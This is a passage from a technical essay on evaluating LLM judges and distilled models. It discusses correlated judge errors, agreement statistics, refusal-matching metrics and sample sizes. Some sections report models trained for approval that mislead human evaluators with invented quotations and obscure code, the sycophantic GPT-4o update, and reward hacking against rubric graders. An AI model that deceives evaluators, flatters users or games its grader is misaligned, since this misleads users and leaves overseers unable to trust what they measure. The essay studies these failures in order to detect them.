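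The newest judges seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, they averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right on only 68%.

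Wrong labels could account for much of the 0.56 correlation. If 4% of the labels are wrong, nearly all the judges will seem to make the same error on those pairs. If each judge also independently errs on 4% of pairs, their measured accuracy would be 92% and their error correlation 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them, which barely changed the correlation. But they report this for their main panel of weaker judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. Re-examining the pairs on which all three strong judges rejected the label could help test whether wrong labels explain their correlation.

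The effective number doesn't measure accuracy either. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

### Training that raises approval without raising quality

A model trained on a grader's approval can come to agree with the grader even if the two started with quite different weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people will like, and the language model is then trained to give such answers more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the people who check the answers. The models answered two-option questions about long stories and wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer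 and ten to judge each program. The last column of the table covers only tasks that the model failed both before and after training.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories, reward model built for the task** | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Stories, general reward model** | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
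| **Programming** | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. In the first, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try. Models trained on actual correctness misled people much less.

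Later work has weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to persuade. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes the original researchers' reply that cutting long texts is common practice, and that a reward model without the story resembles a person with no time to read it.

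The critics repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that with the newer model, the mismatch between reward and accuracy disappeared even when the stories were still cut, so missing text isn't the whole explanation. The original figures are still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after it trains for approval, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF causes this. The critique also suggests that the danger is greatest when the grader can't see what makes an answer right.

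In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive user results.

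OpenAI gives no figures and says that several changes probably combined to cause the problem, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But the check was flawed, because the company's trials with users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts the same kind of ratings.

### Measuring how a model games its grader

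Many developers now train models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt that an LLM grader marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the grader's errors during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader or a strong one. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

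| | Agreement with the checkers before training | Newly credited but rejected, medical | Newly credited but rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini)** | 83% medical, 76% science | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| **Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B)** | 92% on both | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

The cheap grader had an agreement of 83%, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the credit it newly gave on medical questions was for things the answers didn't do. A typical error was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

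Random grader errors may account for part of the rise. Once a model stops improving, there is little real progress left to credit, so a larger share of new credits will be random errors. But the weakly graded medical model also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on a separate medical test, which random errors in the training grader can't explain. The three checkers probably share some errors with the grader too. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so shared leniency would make the true figures higher than the reported ones.

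The strong grader had a different problem, because even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who compared whole answers without it preferred the untrained one. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end of training. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

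### Why agreement statistics miss both problems

Suppose a model and a judge each label 1,000 requests as dangerous or harmless. They agree that 480 are dangerous and 480 are harmless, and disagree on the remaining 40, with each calling 20 of them dangerous. This gives a kappa of 0.92. The four counts would be the same whether every shared label was right or 100 of the requests that both called harmless were in fact dangerous, so every statistic calculated from those counts would be the same too.

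Shared errors count as agreement above chance, so they raise kappa. Error consistency and CAPA can detect these errors, but only because both require the correct answers as input.

The same limit applies to training for approval. The model in effect labels every answer correct, so its raw agreement with the grader is just the approval rate, which rises as the grader misses more errors. Because the model uses only one label, kappa is zero before and after training. Comparing the grader with people may not help either. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the automatic reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The reward would have looked well validated by that comparison, but actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

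Labels can reveal both problems if they come from an independent source, one that doesn't share the grader's mistakes or its limited view of the evidence. If experts checked 50 of the 480 requests that the model and judge both called harmless, they would expect to find about ten dangerous ones in the bad case and none in the good one. A full set of tests can provide independent labels for a program, and readers with the full text and no time limit can provide them for questions about a story. Another company's model is a weaker choice. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, strong judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models.

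A second grader can still give a useful warning during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in the training grader would shift its scores by a constant, so it can't explain why a stronger grader's scores fall while the training grader's rise. However, if both graders wrongly reward the same behavior, both scores will rise.

The independent labels also have to cover answers written after training. In the programming task, evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs written before training but only 52% of those written after it, so a developer who relied on the earlier figure would have overestimated how many errors they caught later.

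## How to measure and report a student's fidelity

Developers who distil a model usually test whether the student has kept the teacher's abilities. Those tests don't show whether safety traits carried over too, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* points out. A single agreement score can't show this either, because it can stay high while a student fails in any of the ways described so far. The eight measures in the table are a proposal based on that evidence, not an established standard. They use refusals as the example, but they work for any behaviour a grader can label.

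| Measure | Failure it exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Four counts for each behaviour** | Rare failures hidden by a high average | Labels for both models' answers |
| **Share of the teacher's refusals matched, and rate of extra refusals** | Lost refusals and excessive refusals | Enough refusals to give a narrow interval |
| **Positive agreement** | Equal refusal rates on different prompts | Nothing beyond the counts |
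| **Kappa with prevalence and bias indices** | Agreement no better than chance, and unequal refusal rates | Nothing beyond the counts |
| **Agreement relative to a control model** | Agreement that doesn't come from this teacher | At least one more model |
| **The teacher's agreement with itself** | Random variation that looks like poor imitation | Several answers to each prompt |
| **Agreement split by whether the teacher was right** | Copied mistakes | Labels from an independent source |
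| **Whole-answer outcomes beside token-level scores** | Wrong, unsafe or endless answers that match token by token | Writing and grading complete answers |

### Counts and rates

A developer who publishes only one thing should publish the four counts, because a reader can calculate most of the other measures from them. Each important behaviour needs its own set, since a single set for "harmful prompts" would combine requests for song lyrics with requests about bombs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested chat models on 876 harmful prompts, of which 112 asked for copyrighted material. The models complied with 46% of those 112, a higher rate than in any other category.

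A student's extra refusals matter as well as its missed ones. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 1.7 billion, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. In one version of the training, each token got credit for how closely the two models would agree on the rest of the answer. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models agree on them easily, and the student learned to refuse nearly everything, although the teacher had refused only 17.5% of the harmless requests. When each token got credit only for agreement at its own position, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's.

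A student that refuses every request matches 100% of its teacher's refusals, so it would look excellent on harmful requests. The fault appears only in the rate of extra refusals, because the student also refuses 100% of the requests its teacher answers.

A report of kappa should include a confidence interval as well as the prevalence and bias indices. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in which five obstetricians judged 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Kappa was 0.45, but its 95% interval ran from 0.22 to 0.67. They also warn that common statistical software often calculates kappa's standard error assuming that the true kappa is zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

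### Controls, independent labels and complete answers

A control model is the most expensive item in the table. For each teacher in their main experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 30 distilled students and 40 controls. Few developers of large language models could afford to train that many. They could instead train a single control, or use an existing model of similar size and ability that never learned from the teacher. Either would show roughly how many of the teacher's refusals a model matches without learning from the teacher, but not how much the result varies between training runs.

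Independent labels can distinguish between students that have the same match rate. Suppose reviewers decide that 150 of a teacher's 200 refusals were right and 50 were unnecessary. Two students each match 120 of the 200, or 60%. One repeats 115 of the right refusals and 5 of the unnecessary ones. The other repeats all 50 unnecessary refusals but only 70 of the right ones, which is fewer than half.

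Whole-answer outcomes are necessary because token-level scores can improve as the answers get worse. *SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a coding model, GLM-4.5-Air, whose distillation loss fell overall while its answers became severely repetitive. Training with the same loss improved a Qwen student, so the developers could not have told from the loss alone which model was failing. A simple program can count the answers that reach the length limit, or flag those in which repetition makes up at least 30% of the tokens, the threshold Yu and colleagues used to select looping answers. Checking whether an answer is correct or safe takes more work.

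### The teacher's agreement with itself

Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a teacher may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Even an exact copy of the teacher would sometimes disagree with it. Larsen measured this variation in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times at four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

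Suppose a teacher refuses a certain prompt with probability p. An exact copy refuses it with the same probability, so one answer from each model will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a teacher refuses a prompt 90% of the time and otherwise complies, two of its answers agree 82% of the time. A student that always refuses this prompt would agree with the teacher 90% of the time, although it is a less exact copy. It is therefore useful to compare a student's score with two others. The agreement between two of the teacher's own answers is the expected score of an exact copy, and the agreement between one of the teacher's answers and its most common answer is the highest expected score any student could get.

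For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, which gives an estimate of the ceiling. On a test with two labels, the same figure would mean that an exact copy scores between 86% and 92.5%. The ceiling depends heavily on temperature. It was 98.7% at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, and 90.3% at temperature one. Both of these figures are somewhat too high because they compare one answer with the majority of only five answers, including that one.

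When refusals are rare, developers should calculate the teacher's self-agreement on refusals separately. Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, a teacher always refuses 150 and refuses another 100 half the time, so it refuses about 200 in each run. Two runs agree on 99.5% of prompts, but the second run repeats only 175 of the first run's 200 refusals, or 87.5%. A student that matched 85% of the teacher's refusals would look flawed if the target were 100%, but an exact copy would match only about 87.5%. To correct for chance agreement, Vanbelle and colleagues advise using Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because two runs of one model are interchangeable.

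Some of this variation comes from the grader. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama, this happened on only one of 643 prompts. Having the grader label some identical answers twice is a simple way to measure its inconsistency.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes the teacher's majority label more reliable. In Larsen's data, the majority label from three answers matched the one from all 20 on 95.1% of prompts, and the label from ten answers matched it on 97.8%. But a majority label hides occasional failures. If a student complies with a dangerous request three times in ten, its majority label is still "refusal". A developer who samples ten answers per prompt should also report the number of dangerous prompts the student complied with at least once.

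### How many refusals a test needs

If a teacher refuses 2% of prompts, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten refusals. If Student A matches one of the ten, its match rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Matching 20 of 200 gives the same rate with an interval of about 7% to 15%, but collecting 200 refusals by random sampling takes about 10,000 prompts.

These figures use the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

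[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For one match in ten, it gives an interval from −9% to 29%. For no matches in ten, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer were certain that the student never refuses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both formulas on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the interval from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, can also collapse to zero width when every observation is zero.

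All these intervals assume that the prompts are independent. If a developer writes 50 dangerous requests and rewords each one ten times, the 500 resulting prompts provide much less information than 500 separate requests would. Kowalska and colleagues describe the same problem with dogs' eyes, because what an examiner sees in one eye can influence the rating of the other. They recommend methods that treat the two eyes as a group, and a developer can group rewordings of one request in the same way.

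The Wilson formula applies to simple shares, such as the match rate, but not to kappa or positive agreement. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that no sample size can guarantee a precise kappa, because with two raters some pattern of labels gives a standard error above 0.3 at any sample size. The article treats this as a reason to consider AC1. But the worst patterns are presumably those in which the rare label appears only a few times even in a very large sample, so a developer would do better to collect more of the rare cases.

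### When a test finds no failures

If a student matches the teacher's refusals on all n test prompts, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A student that fails on a share p of such prompts has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of showing no failures on n independent prompts. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is known as the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30 when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect.

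A student that matches all 200 of a teacher's refusals in a test might still miss up to 1.5% of refusals in use. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, a developer would need to test it on 3,000 refusals without a miss. If the teacher refuses 2% of prompts, finding that many refusals would take about 150,000 random prompts.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex in drug trials. If a developer tests 500 refusals spread evenly over ten languages and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% overall but 6% for each language.

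When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how well the test detects them. If a grader detects only 70% of unsafe answers, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. For 200 prompts, that is 2.1% instead of 1.5%.

### Adding rare cases and reweighting the result

A balanced test set, like the one in the earlier comparison of coefficients, provides enough rare cases without thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose the set has 500 prompts that the teacher refuses and 500 that the teacher answers. If Student A keeps its earlier error rates, it refuses 50 of the first group and about four of the second. Student A and the teacher then agree on 50 + 496 = 546 of 1,000 prompts, or about 55%.

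The student hasn't changed, so the fall from 97.4% to 55% comes entirely from the mix of prompts. To estimate agreement in ordinary use, the developer puts these results into the earlier weighted average:

0.02 × 50/500 + 0.98 × 496/500 = 0.974

This recovers the 97.4%. The developer can reweight the four counts in the same way. For a total of 10,000 ordinary prompts, each of the 500 refused prompts counts as 0.4 and each of the others as 19.6. This gives a = 20, b = 180, c = 78 and d = 9,722, almost exactly the original counts. The developer should use these reweighted counts to calculate kappa and positive agreement for ordinary use.

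The larger number of refusals narrows the interval around the match rate to about 8% to 13%. The rate of extra refusals is much less certain, since four in 500 gives an interval of about 0.3% to 2.0%, or about 30 to 200 extra refusals in 9,800 ordinary prompts. A sensible test set would therefore contain more ordinary prompts than refused ones, especially because ordinary prompts are easy to collect. A moderate imbalance barely lowers kappa, as in the earlier example from *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*.

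Reweighting assumes that the developer knows how common refusals are in ordinary use, and that each group in the test resembles its counterpart there. The added refusals are the more likely source of error. Suppose 400 of the 500 are responses to blunt requests, and Student A matches 12% of them. The other 100 are responses to subtle requests, and it matches 2% of those. Its match rate in the test is 10%. If only a fifth of refusals in ordinary use are responses to blunt requests, its match rate there is 4%. The developer can correct for this by weighting blunt and subtle requests separately, but only after noticing the difference. Collot and colleagues similarly warn that adding rare cases can make a test set artificial.

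### The bias from using the teacher to find rare cases

Prompts that the teacher refused work well for measuring how many of its refusals the student repeats. But using only these prompts gives misleading results about whether either model is right, because reviewers never see the requests that the teacher wrongly answered.

In the earlier example of a faulty teacher, 100 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous and the teacher refused 60 of them. If reviewers check only those 60, the teacher appears to have caught every dangerous request, and so does a student that copies it exactly. A student that refuses all 100 gets no credit for the other 40, and those refusals seem unnecessary if reviewers compare it only with the teacher.

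Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the same rates hold for people who had no biopsy, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan's true sensitivity is closer to 57%.

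The remedy is to have reviewers label a random sample of the prompts the teacher answered, and then reweight. The result can be very unstable when the sample contains few dangerous requests. Suppose a teacher refuses 200 of 10,000 prompts, 150 of them rightly, and reviewers check 500 of the 9,800 it answered. Each dangerous request they find represents about 20. The estimated share of dangerous requests that the teacher caught is 100% if reviewers find none, 88% if they find one, and 79% if they find two. Even if they find none, by the rule of three the teacher could have missed about 59, which would put its rate as low as 72%.

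Using more than one way to find dangerous requests makes the estimate steadier. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* did this with three cervical cancer tests in India. The researchers grouped women by the eight possible combinations of test results, then weighted those who had tissue results to represent all 2,331 women in the study. A developer could group prompts by whether the teacher refuses, whether the student refuses and whether a separate safety classifier flags them. Reviewers would then check every prompt in the small groups and a random sample from the large group in which neither model refused and the classifier flagged nothing.

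The experts who judge the flagged prompts should also judge at least some of the unflagged ones, even though leaving all of those to an LLM judge would save money. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

### Choosing between students with several numbers

Collot and colleagues object to reporting two error rates when choosing between judges, because one judge may be better on one rate and worse on the other. They prefer a single number, balanced accuracy. Students can also rank differently on different measures, and reporting eight measures makes this problem worse.

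A single number always contains a judgement about which errors matter more. It is better to make that judgement openly, by giving a missed refusal a weight w relative to an unnecessary one:

cost = w × missed refusals + extra refusals

The table applies this to the three students from the earlier example, each tested on the same 10,000 prompts.

| Weight of a missed refusal | Student A (180 missed, 80 extra) | Student B (0 missed, 260 extra) | Student C (200 missed, 0 extra) |
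|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 260 | 260 | 200 |
| **2** | 440 | 260 | 400 |
| **10** | 1,880 | 260 | 2,000 |

Raw agreement sets the weight at 1, so it favours the student that never refuses. Youden's J in effect sets it at 49 on this test set. Student B is best at any weight above 1.3, so people who disagree about whether a missed refusal is twice or 100 times as bad can still choose the same student. When the best student depends on the weight, the developer has to decide how much each error matters rather than rely on a coefficient.

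The weight can also vary with severity. Failing to refuse a request for a nerve agent might count 1,000 times as much as failing to refuse a request for song lyrics. If some of the teacher's refusals were unnecessary, evaluators should identify missed and extra refusals by comparing the student with independent labels instead of the teacher.

Picking the main measure before seeing the results is even more important when there are several to choose from. Kowalska and colleagues recommend registering the whole plan in advance, as the study of dogs' eyes did.

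### The cost of labels

Expert labels can be very expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or nearly $4,000 each.

Most of the labels needed to compare refusals take much less work. In their SafeSteer experiments, Li and colleagues detected refusals on harmless prompts by searching for a list of typical phrases, and used an LLM judge to correct the search's errors on the teacher's responses. Experts can then concentrate on the informative cases. In Student A's test of 10,000 prompts, only 280 drew a refusal from at least one model. Reviewing those and a random 500 of the rest would take 780 labels instead of 10,000.

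Statistical methods can reduce the number further. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) uses the labels collected so far to choose which items to label next, for problems where the rare class may be one case in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the computing needed to generate enough answers to see a rare failure at all. Its method periodically shifts computing effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure, then accounts for this when estimating the failure's probability. The method uses signals from inside the model, so only developers with access to those signals can use it.

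### Verbal thresholds for kappa

The 1977 verbal scale for kappa, by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, is a poor way to decide whether a student is good enough, because it ignores the mix of labels and its boundaries aren't based on harm. Suppose a teacher refuses 200 of 10,000 prompts, and a student refuses 140 of those and no others. The student's kappa is 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on the scale, although it complies with 60 requests that the teacher refused. Student B complies with none of the teacher's refused requests, but its kappa of 0.59 is only "moderate".

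Vanbelle and colleagues also object that the labels ignore uncertainty and that acceptable agreement depends on the use. A value of 0.71 is labelled "substantial" whether its interval starts at 0.69 or 0.49. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, an earlier guide by the same researchers, notes that agreement of 0.70 might be fine for measuring runners' heart rates after a race, but for fetal heart recordings it could mean that some patients get unnecessary treatment and others too little.

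A developer can instead base the threshold on how much harm is tolerable. If a service receives 100 dangerous requests a day and its developer will tolerate at most one unsafe answer among them, the student may answer no more than 1% of dangerous requests unsafely. By the rule of three, a test would need at least 300 such requests without a failure to show that the student meets this limit.

### Answers that do not fit two labels

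Many answers are neither refusals nor full compliance. Larsen had two LLM judges label the same 35,005 responses from two models as refusal, partial help or compliance. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.62. One judge labeled 87% as refusals and the other 80%, mainly because they distinguished refusal from partial help differently. A student's measured refusal rate can therefore change by seven percentage points when only the grader changes.

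If a developer has to use two labels, it helps to calculate the results twice, counting partial help first as compliance and then as refusal, to check whether the conclusion depends on that choice. In Larsen's data, 24.9% of prompts changed label across runs when there were three labels. The figure was 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Severity weights can also keep partial help separate from full compliance. If partial help has a weight of 1 and full compliance a weight of 5, a student that partly helps with ten dangerous requests has a severity score of 10, while one that fully complies with the same ten scores 50. With only two labels, both students would have ten failures.

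A single scale can miss faults in a long answer. For example, a medical reply can be accurate but leave out a serious risk. The developer can split the judgement into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contains a false statement and whether it mentions the risk, and report four counts for each. Every question needs its own labels and enough rare cases to give a useful interval, so the developer has to choose the few questions that matter most.
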